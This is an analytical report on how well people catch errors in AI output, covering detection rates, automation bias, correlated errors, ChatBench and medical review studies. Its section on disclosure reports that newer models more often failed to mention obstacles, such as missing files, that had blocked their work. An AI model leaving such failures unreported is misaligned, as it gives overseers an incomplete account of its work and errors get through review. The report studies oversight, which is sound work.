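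The officer is equally careful with both tools. B makes half as many errors as A, but it has more final errors because it makes more omissions. If an upgrade reduced both kinds of error and the officer kept checking in the same way, the final error rate would fall, even if the overall detection rate also fell.

Reviewers may check a better tool's output less, because checking it finds fewer errors. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where this e is the constant 2.718… and κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. This example sets κ at 5 minutes and keeps Lijo's earlier figures of 10 minutes for an error that is found and 600 for one that is missed. A reviewer who knows the tool's error rate and minimises total time will check each of tool A's outputs for about 12 minutes and catch 92% of the errors,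 and will check each of tool B's for about 9 minutes and catch 83%. The final error rate is about 0.85% in both cases, so the better tool saves time but doesn't improve the finished work. The exact equality depends on the shape of the search curve, but a lower expected error rate justifies less checking whatever the shape.

In a model by Huang and colleagues, a small difference in a worker's ability to find errors can determine whether the worker checks the AI's output or accepts it unchecked. A better AI can therefore lower the quality of some workers' output even if they act rationally, because they must do the checking while the institution bears much of the harm from mistakes.

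In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess job applications and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with the worse AI. The effect was concentrated among more experienced recruiters.

Reviewers who overestimate a tool check too little even by their own standards. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every wrong figure when told the true error rate, but only 25% of them when told the rate was 3%, which left wrong figures in 22.5% of all briefs. A person might react less sharply, since the AI reviewer had explicit costs in its instructions and nearly always checked either everything or nothing.

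Factors unrelated to costs also affect d. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) calls the prevalence effect. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade from an AI than from another teacher. Organisations need measured detection rates, which a later section covers, because reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing a programming agent, participants were often very confident while missing defects.

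### Errors that the tool and the reviewer share

Review works best when the reviewer is good at the cases the tool gets wrong. Radpour (2026) argues on these grounds in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that even a mediocre AI can make a laboratory safer. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards, an AI misses 30%, and their misses are independent, only 6% of hazards get past both. Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors are the most dangerous case.

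Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a formula that takes the correlation into account. If the tool is wrong on a share e of cases, the reviewer working alone would be wrong on a share m, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share both get wrong = e·m + ρ√(e(1 − e)m(1 − m)).

For tool A, e is 10%. Suppose m is 20%, and the officer catches the tool's error on any row they would have got right alone. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2% of rows, as in the original example. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 5.6% of rows, and the detection rate falls from 80% to 44%, although neither the tool nor the officer has become less accurate.

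If a contract amendment is in a different folder, the tool and the officer could easily both rely on the original agreement and reach the same outdated notice period. The officer may then become more confident because the tool gave the same answer. Kong and colleagues show that when people treat such shared evidence as independent, an AI's advice can make them less accurate than they would have been alone. If the overlap in evidence is large enough, some improvements in the AI reduce their accuracy further.

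Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, calculated how often people reading breast X-rays would miss cancers when using software that marks suspicious areas. In their illustrative figures, 90% of cancers are easy to spot and 10% are difficult. The software misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. Its misses make little difference on easy cases, where readers overlook 14% of the cancers it has marked and 18% of those it has not. On difficult cases, readers overlook 40% of marked cancers and 90% of unmarked ones. Overall, they miss 18.9% of cancers.

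If the developers made the software ten times less likely to miss easy cancers, its miss rate would fall from 10.4% to 4.7%, but readers using it would still miss 18.7% of cancers. The same improvement on difficult cancers would reduce the software's miss rate only to 6.7%, but readers would miss 17.1%. On a benchmark with the same mix of cases, the first upgrade would therefore score higher, even though readers would miss more cancers with it. Readers would still miss 16.6% with perfect software, because they sometimes dismiss cancers that it has marked.

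Adding a second reviewer helps less when both tend to miss the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Two fully independent reviewers, each as good as the best system, would catch about as many. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions.

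### Errors of unequal severity

The formula counts every wrong output equally, but accounting for severity can change which tool is better. After review, tool A leaves 4 false entries and 16 omissions per 1,000 rows, and tool B leaves 1 false entry and 24 omissions. A has fewer final errors, but B does less harm overall if a false entry is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as an omission. A department can account for severity by calculating a final error rate for each kind of error and multiplying it by the harm an error of that kind does, though it then needs a separate detection rate for each kind.

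The model is also based on one reviewer with stable habits, but a tired officer may catch fewer errors in row 390 than in row 10. Whether AI improves the table also depends on how many errors the officer makes without it. In the original example, both tools improve the table if the officer gets 3% of rows wrong by hand, but make it worse if the officer gets only 1% wrong.

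## Whether an AI's score alone predicts the results of people who use it

Estimating a final error rate requires studying the reviewers, and most organisations have only the AI's score. That score might still be enough if people get better results when they use higher-scoring AIs. To test this, researchers need answers to the same questions from the AI alone, from people alone, and from people using the AI.

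### The same questions, with and without people

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) collected all three for 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of school and university subjects. Of these questions, 228 were in mathematics at three levels, 84 were in physics and 84 were about moral judgements. The 650 participants lived in the US and came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each received $5 for about 25 minutes' work, plus ten cents per correct answer.

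Each participant answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, which ran on either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Both models date from 2024, and participants didn't know which one they had. In the answer-first condition, people had to answer each question themselves before they could open the chat. In the direct-to-AI condition, they could start chatting immediately. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so everyone had to type their own requests.

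The team also tested each model alone, 50 times per question, in two formats. In the letter-only format, which many leaderboards use, the model may reply only with the letter of its chosen option. In the free-text format, it gets just the question and the options, and can work through the problem as it would in a chat. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o got 49% right in the letter-only format and 85% in free text, while people using it got 70%. Across both models and all five sets of questions, letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average, and free-text scores differed by 10.

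The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with free-text scores for the models and direct-to-AI results for the people using them.

| | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80 | 99 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| High-school mathematics | 43 | 85 | 70 | 64 | 62 |
| College mathematics | 34 | 73 | 52 | 41 | 46 |
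| Physics | 51 | 97 | 84 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral judgements | 76 | 72 | 79 | 49 | 72 |
| Average | 57 | 85 | 75 | 61 | 67 |

The models' scores alone ranked them correctly, since GPT-4o scored higher in every row, both alone and with people. But they overstated its lead, which was about 25 points alone, 9 points with people who went straight to the chatbot, and 5 points with people who answered first. A buyer might reasonably choose the smaller model if it is much cheaper. Two models this far apart are also easy to rank. In a pilot with 100 people, the researchers found no significant difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and dropped GPT-4o mini from the main study.

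On average, GPT-4o's score alone was 10 points higher than its users' accuracy, and Llama's was 6 points lower. The largest gap was on moral judgements, where Llama got 49% alone and people using it got 72%, probably because most of them could answer these questions without help. On elementary mathematics, GPT-4o's error rate was 1% and its users' was 8%. Today's best models would get nearly all these questions right, but a near-perfect score can still fail to predict many of the users' errors.

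### Right on average, wrong on individual questions

The free-text scores predicted users' results much less well on individual questions. The correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was 0.45 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.46 in the answer-first condition. These correlations are below 1 partly because of noise, since only a handful of people answered each question with each model. Chang and colleagues therefore simulated results with the same small samples, assuming users were right exactly as often as the model on every question, and got correlations between 0.88 and 0.94.

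An AI's score can predict people's average score without predicting which questions they get wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose an AI alone gets 80 of 100 questions right. People using it get 9 of those 80 wrong, perhaps because they ask badly, and 9 of the other 20 right, perhaps because they spot the AI's mistake. They also score 80%, so the AI's score predicts their average exactly. But the correlation between the AI's results and theirs is only 0.44, about the same as in ChatBench. Of the 20 questions that people get wrong, the AI alone also gets only 11 wrong. A manager who arranged a second check for just the 20 questions the AI alone gets wrong would miss the other 9.

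The differences between users' accuracy and the model's cancelled out more with Llama than with GPT-4o. Llama's users were less accurate than the model alone on 39% of questions and more accurate on 44%, while GPT-4o's users were less accurate on 57% and more accurate on 15%. Averaging still makes the model's score a better predictor. Across the ten pairs of averages in the table, the correlation between the model's score and its users' score is about 0.75.

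Much of the difference arose before participants had an answer to judge. Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the user asks the question almost as written, the model answers and the user submits that answer. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which people ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone always got right. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. Users had often asked a related but different question, or left out a number needed to solve the problem.

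Conversation could also help. Users correctly answered some questions that the model alone almost never got right. In nearly half of these conversations, the model had given the correct answer. In the rest, people found it without the model's having given it, and they overruled Llama's mistakes more often than GPT-4o's.

Kong and colleagues found the 3-point gap between GPT-4o and its users in ChatBench's answer-first condition. It is smaller than the gap in the table, probably because they kept only cases where the chatbot recommended a definite answer. This suggests that a tool with fixed instructions, such as the one that fills in the contract table, would avoid much of the loss in ChatBench, because the officer doesn't write the requests. The officer still has to judge the answers, and ChatBench is weaker evidence about that.

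When Chang and colleagues combined the model's score with how well people did alone, the correlation with users' accuracy on each question rose slightly, to 0.63 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.55 in the answer-first condition. They also trained a copy of GPT-4o on the real conversations to simulate a user. On new questions, the simulated users' results had a correlation of 0.63 with those of real GPT-4o users, compared with 0.49 for the model's free-text score. For Llama, the correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65. Simulated users could make such studies cheaper, but training them first requires conversations with real users.

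### Better than whom?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of this question, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks where people made decisions, and results were better in tasks where they created content. According to MIT Sloan, combinations also did better when people were already more accurate than the AI.

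The split between decision and creation tasks matters for review because checking a table cell is a decision, while drafting a memo is creation. The experiments came from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, only seven months after ChatGPT's release, so most of them probably tested older systems that gave a recommendation and couldn't discuss it. The direction of the result may hold for current tools, but its size is out of date.

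Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reach a much more positive conclusion in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They reanalysed the ChatBench data with a statistical model that adjusts for each question's difficulty and each person's ability. They estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16.

These findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Vaccaro and colleagues compare people using AI with the better of the human or the AI alone, while Riedl and Weidmann compare them with the human alone. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In ChatBench, people with GPT-4o averaged 75%, which was 18 points better than people alone but 10 points worse than GPT-4o alone. People with Llama beat people alone by 10 points and Llama alone by 6.

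The right comparison depends on what the organisation could do instead. If a person has to make the decision anyway, comparing people who use the tool with people working alone shows whether the tool helps. If the purchasing department could use the table unchecked, the department needs to compare the results of people using the tool with those of the tool alone to see whether review is worth paying for.

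Riedl and Weidmann also make a stronger claim, with less convincing evidence, that people gain even from a model that is worse than they are and even on questions it can't solve. They put Llama's accuracy alone at 39%, below the 55.5% that people managed, but this appears to be its score when it answered with only a letter. When Llama could write out its answers, it got more than 60%. The team used the same kind of letter-only score to decide which questions the AI couldn't solve, so it might have solved some of them if it could have worked through the problem. A separate analysis with free-text scores supports a smaller effect. On questions that the person and the AI would both probably get wrong alone, the pair did 4.6 points better than the more accurate of the two.

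They also reanalysed an older experiment that is closer to reviewing finished output. In it, 1,621 people judged the tone of book or beer reviews, or answered logical-reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. Most of them saw an AI's answer with its confidence and an explanation, but couldn't ask it anything. On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer were more accurate overall than people alone or the AI alone. But on all 23 questions the AI got wrong, people who had seen its answer did worse than people who hadn't. On the logical-reasoning questions of these, their accuracy was an average of 14 points lower.

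The earlier calculation of errors shared by the tool and the reviewer assumed that the officer would catch any mistake by the tool on a row they would have got right alone. These results suggest this was too optimistic, because a wrong answer can mislead someone who would otherwise have been right.

### Choosing between AI answers

People may do better when they can compare two AI answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports two quiz tournaments with 16 AI systems and 23 experienced players in nine teams. On one type of question, the human players first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence level and an explanation, and gave the team's final answer.

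The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the players' first answers and 59.4% for an AI answer picked at random. The average score of the AI systems would therefore have underestimated the teams by 22 points. Picking a correct AI answer whenever there was one would have given 77.6%, slightly less than the teams achieved. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers, so people contributed mainly by choosing well between answers they hadn't produced.

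The stated confidence levels barely helped when people and AI disagreed. Agreement between answers influenced people more and could mislead them. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to switch to it 64.5% of the time.

The question writers looked for questions that were hard for both people and AI, but in different ways. This gave the teams unusually good chances to correct the AI and be corrected by it, so the gains would probably be smaller on ordinary work.

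### Updates that make users' knowledge out of date

To judge when to trust a tool, users need to know where it tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Kong and colleagues cite a 2019 study of updates by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that a more capable AI can reduce a team's performance. This happens when a new version is more accurate overall but makes mistakes on cases the old one handled well, because users who have learned to trust the tool on those cases may not check them.

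Suppose the old version of the contract tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 rows, 90 of them in scanned contracts. The officer has learned this and checks every scanned contract carefully, so the officer catches those 90 errors, leaving 10. An update halves the errors to 50, with 20 in scanned contracts and 30 in contracts with amendments, which the old version read correctly. If the officer keeps checking only the scanned contracts, the final table has 30 errors instead of 10, even though the new version would score higher on a benchmark.

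A higher score can't rule this out, because the score also rises when an update fixes more errors than it introduces. The department would have to run both versions on the same contracts and list the rows that only the old version got right. It could then tell the officer where to look.

Users can also learn for themselves if they find out quickly when they are wrong. When the two AI systems in the quiz tournament disagreed, teams picked the correct answer 27% of the time in early rounds and 75% in later ones. But in another part of the game, where teams could silence an AI that kept giving wrong answers, 73% of their decisions to do so came later than was best. The purchasing department would learn even more slowly, because a wrong expiry date may go unnoticed for a year.

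The right amount of trust also changes with the model. When people and GPT-4o disagreed in the ChatBench data, people chose GPT-4o's answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that used each person's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on the question to choose the answer more likely to be right. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. The same method with Llama lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because people could judge Llama's particular answer and reasoning, which the rule didn't use.

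### From quiz questions to professional work

Unlike a contracts officer, ChatBench's participants had no document to check an answer against, little at stake and often little knowledge of the subject. Working alone, they got 34% right on college mathematics, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Kong and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to fields such as medicine or hiring, and Gor and colleagues give a similar warning about medical diagnosis and legal review.

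The size of the gains therefore shouldn't be expected to carry over to professional work. A lawyer reading a familiar kind of contract has less to gain from a good model than people who can barely do a task alone. The moral questions are perhaps the closest parallel to professional work, because people were already good at them. On those questions, the models scored 23 points apart alone but only 7 points apart when people used them, so the AI's score may matter less when its users are competent. However, this comparison covers only one subject and two models.

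The finding that people's requests differ from benchmark questions is more likely to apply at work, at least to tools that staff use by chatting. Professionals should have a better sense of which details matter, but they may leave out some that seem too obvious to mention.

Skill at a task differs from skill at using AI for it. Riedl and Weidmann estimate a correlation of 0.34 between people's ability when working alone and their ability when working with AI, or 0.64 among those who answered more questions alone. In the quiz tournament, the strongest teams were not the best at deciding when to rely on the AI. An organisation that assigns review to its best specialists may therefore get worse results than it expects, although neither study tested specialists at their own jobs.

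Results from medicine are mixed. Kong and colleagues cite research in which AI predictions did not reliably improve the work of expert radiologists. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups combining doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the doctors and the models made different errors that cancelled out.

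Pooling diagnoses this way works best if the doctors reach theirs independently, but a reviewer who starts from the AI's answer may lose that independence. A department could preserve it by having the officer fill in a sample of rows before seeing the tool's version. In ChatBench, answering first made no difference to average accuracy with GPT-4o, and with Llama it was associated with accuracy about 3 points higher. Filling in the sample would take as long as doing those rows by hand, so it makes most sense for the few fields where a mistake would be serious.

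## Whether reviewers notice the errors

The people in ChatBench and the quiz tournament were trying to answer questions, whereas a contracts officer has to check answers that are already written. Many of the experiments closest to that job come from medicine.

### Drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area to answer 18 messages from fictitious patients. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication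 of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one dealt with all four. Between 13 and 15 of them handled each error inadequately. The remaining third is the share of errors that physicians both noticed and fixed (d × g in the formula for the final error rate), so the detection rate may have been a little higher.

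In Biro's study, seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four others edited it but left the error in, so edits were not a reliable sign of careful review. *Looks Fine to Me* similarly concluded from interviews that the amount of interaction with an AI is not in itself evidence of effective oversight. Afterwards, 90% of Biro's physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought they were safe to use.

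The study included only 20 physicians and four errors, so it can't give a precise detection rate for other work or show which kinds of error are hardest to see. None of the physicians wrote replies from scratch, so we don't know how many of these mistakes they would have made without AI.

### Wrong suggestions in diagnosis

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how wrong suggestions affect people who can see the evidence themselves. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

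*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in brain scans, with and without an AI. The AI sometimes marked harmless features as aneurysms. The table gives percentages from both experiments.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated normal, no AI | Same scans rated normal, false AI finding |
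|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7 | 19.8 | 63.3 | 23.3 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 | 60.0 | 46.7 |
| High | 82.3 | 45.5 | 63.3 | 63.3 |

Inexperienced readers did badly in both experiments. Very experienced readers lost 37 points on the mammograms but none on the brain scans. This may be because a false aneurysm finding marks a spot that an expert can inspect and dismiss, while a BI-RADS rating applies to the whole image. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most where its output is easy to check, but nobody has tested the idea directly, and the aneurysm study had so few readers that the contrast could be partly due to chance.

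The mammography figures also overstate the harm somewhat, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so some of the drop is the loss of good advice. A comparison with no advice would be fairer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were still significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without AI.

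Language models can mislead physicians in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations for each case. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

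Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given a set with errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If these averages cover all six cases, and the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three faulty cases was about 28 points. The trial shows that training didn't fully protect these physicians from faulty recommendations. As Sánchez points out, it can't show whether training helped, because every participant had received it.

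People may also make the same mistake as a tool without being influenced by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but physicians saw them in only some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant.

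If the hidden suggestions are a fair baseline, about 70% of the wrong diagnoses that matched the AI's would have happened anyway. These shared errors make a second reviewer less useful, and telling the physician to be more sceptical of the AI would do little to prevent them. The physician would need other information, such as a test result.

Results are better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical AI from Google. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses, though this figure includes only the hallucinations they recognised. When cardiologists oversaw AMIE, they identified most of the hallucinations, and their assessments had fewer errors overall. In one example, AMIE assumed a patient's sex, and in another it described a heart-scan feature that the scan report never mentioned. A cardiologist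 with the record open can check claims like these quickly.

### What makes errors easy to miss

Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing in the output shows that something is missing. A lawyer can check a fabricated citation or a misstated ruling against the legal record, but Williams argues that lawyers can't, even in principle, fulfil their duty to catch a missing precedent by reviewing a draft.

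In 2026, New York's court system adopted a model rule on AI that judges may apply to filings in their courts. It requires filers to review AI-assisted documents carefully and ensure that they contain no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material." This wording does not mention errors of omission. A brief whose citations are all real can still omit the ruling that decides the case, and one New York judge called this a major problem with AI-generated filings.

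Reviewers can sometimes check output without redoing all the work. To check the liability column of the contract table, the officer could search each contract for "liability" and "limit" and count the caps before looking at the tool's entry. That takes longer than confirming the caps the tool listed, but much less time than reading each contract in full.

Reviewers can take the absence of an AI prompt as a sign that nothing is wrong. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The size of the drop is uncertain because the sample was small and was chosen to include many AI errors.

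Research on automation bias also uses the words "commission" and "omission" for the reviewer's own mistakes. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) defines a commission error as following wrong advice and an omission error as failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. An omission in a tool's output can therefore cause the reviewer to miss the same thing, as happened with the unmarked cancers.

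People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that because of this, very accurate output can take more effort to check than mediocre output. If the officer checks a cell every ten seconds, an error comes up about every three minutes when one cell in 20 is wrong, but only about every 33 minutes when one in 200 is wrong, and the officer has to stay just as alert in between.

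Biro's team suspected that this had happened even in their study, since most of the drafts were fine. But 22% of the drafts contained errors, as did 30% of Dratsch's later suggestions and half of the recommendations in the faulty group of the Pakistani trial. A good tool errs much less often, so reviewers might miss a larger share of its errors than these experiments suggest. However, no real patient was at risk in any of the three experiments, and people may be more careful when one is.

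People also seem to notice fewer errors when they are short of time. Reviews cited by van Zyl found automation bias more often when people had to decide quickly, and it affected experienced practitioners too. In the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, one person said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". People also checked less when the stakes seemed low, which can be a sensible use of limited time. Another interviewee became more careful only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

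Sánchez considers it plausible that confident, well-written output makes people more trusting, but found no study that tested this directly. In one experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. By contrast, the Monash study found that teachers were more willing to accept an unfairly harsh grade from an AI. How hard advice is to check may matter more than its apparent source. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more as independent checking gets harder.

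### Whether better tools make reviewers less careful

Dell'Acqua's experiment is the best-known evidence that reviewers become less careful as a tool improves. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately.

Each recruiter assessed 44 applications for a software job and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so each one had a correct answer. One group of recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew which accuracy to expect. They also had eight practice rounds with the AI and feedback before the 32 applications that counted, and they could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

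The difference in accuracy was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time with no AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The gap between the two AI groups was barely statistically significant, and only on a measure that also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. He also notes that the instructions described one AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some".

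The figures also fit poorly with the idea that recruiters stopped paying attention. A recruiter who accepted everything the stronger AI recommended would have been right 85% of the time. To score 74.4%, recruiters must have overturned at least 12% of its correct recommendations, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes. Their main problem was probably that they overruled the AI on the wrong applications. Physicians in a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, had a similar problem, scoring 76% with access to GPT-4 when GPT-4 scored 92% by itself.

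Dell'Acqua's mathematical model supports the "asleep" explanation, but partly because of what it assumes. In the model, a recruiter either follows the machine or makes the effort to investigate, and investigating always gives the right answer. With a useless machine, the recruiter therefore always investigates and makes perfect decisions. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that real effort is less reliable but argues, correctly, that the basic tension would remain. However, how much accuracy an organisation loses depends on how good its reviewers are when they try, and the recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time.

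Other evidence suggests that people rely less on a tool that fails more often, but only slightly less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed, depending on their group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. At the success rates shown in the examples, that chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so its value fell by 20 cents while the bids fell by only 6. The experiment measured willingness to use a tool, so it is only indirect evidence about how carefully people check one.

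A reviewer who checks less often may still be good at spotting errors. In Lijo's test, an AI reviewer fixed the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line exposing the error, and missed it only when it had not looked up such a line. If people behave similarly, an organisation could restore detection by paying for more checking. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate, so the savings from a better tool may be smaller than they appear.

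More checking won't help if reviewers lose the skill they need to spot errors. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who began using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients or the season may have differed between the two periods, so this is early evidence.

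These studies give good reason to expect that reviewers will check a better tool's output less, but they give a buyer little reason to choose a worse tool. A department that upgrades should measure its reviewers' detection rate again.

### What the tool discloses

An omission is much easier to find if the tool reports what it could not do. Suppose the amendments to 20 of the 400 contracts are in files that the tool can't open. If it lists the 20 failures, the officer can open those files and check them in under two hours, at five minutes each. If it fills in the rows from the original contracts without saying so, the officer sees 20 plausible rows. To find them, the officer has to look for amendments to all 400 contracts, which takes about 33 hours.

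Newer models don't always disclose problems more often. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests the GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these failures. A buyer therefore needs to test disclosure in the finished tool, with its own instructions, by removing a few files and checking whether the tool reports them missing. A benchmark that scores only the finished table would give two tools the same mark for the same 20 wrong rows, even if one had warned the officer.

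Reviewers may miss an error even when the AI discloses what led to it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the AI agent had made. It helped reviewers find errors faster but did not improve their accuracy. A reviewer given a list of assumptions still has to work out which one is false, but has much less to judge when told that a particular file would not open.

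### Remedies

One remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), sleep experts marked brief awakenings in patients' recordings by hand and could then revise their marks using an AI's suggestions. They were generally unable to use the suggestions well. After revising, one expert had missed the fewest awakenings but had also added many false ones, mostly by accepting the AI's suggestions. Judging first kept the AI from influencing the experts' initial marks, but they still had to decide which suggestions to accept.

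*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues on cognitive forcing, which means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. These designs reduced over-reliance, but people rated them less favourably than interfaces that demanded less effort. A department that lets staff choose their own interface may therefore lose the benefit.

Explanations have had mixed results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5 points and a ranked list of five possible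 diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors, but their data on wrong answers give this only limited support. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. With the ranked list, they followed the first choice 80% of the time. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning. On cases where it was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning gave no significant advantage, although this comparison leaves out the cases where the format could have mattered most.

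In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning also did not reduce the effect of its misleading answers. The ranked list's poor result matters for tool designers, who might reasonably expect a list of alternatives to encourage doubt.

Links to the source are more promising in principle because they let the reviewer check a claim without relying on the model's account of it. Sánchez cites a review that recommends answers tied to identified sources over written justifications, but that recommendation isn't a measurement of how many more errors reviewers catch. Links also can't lead reviewers to a clause the tool missed, so they should help mainly with errors in what the tool reported.

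General warnings seem to do little to help reviewers notice errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

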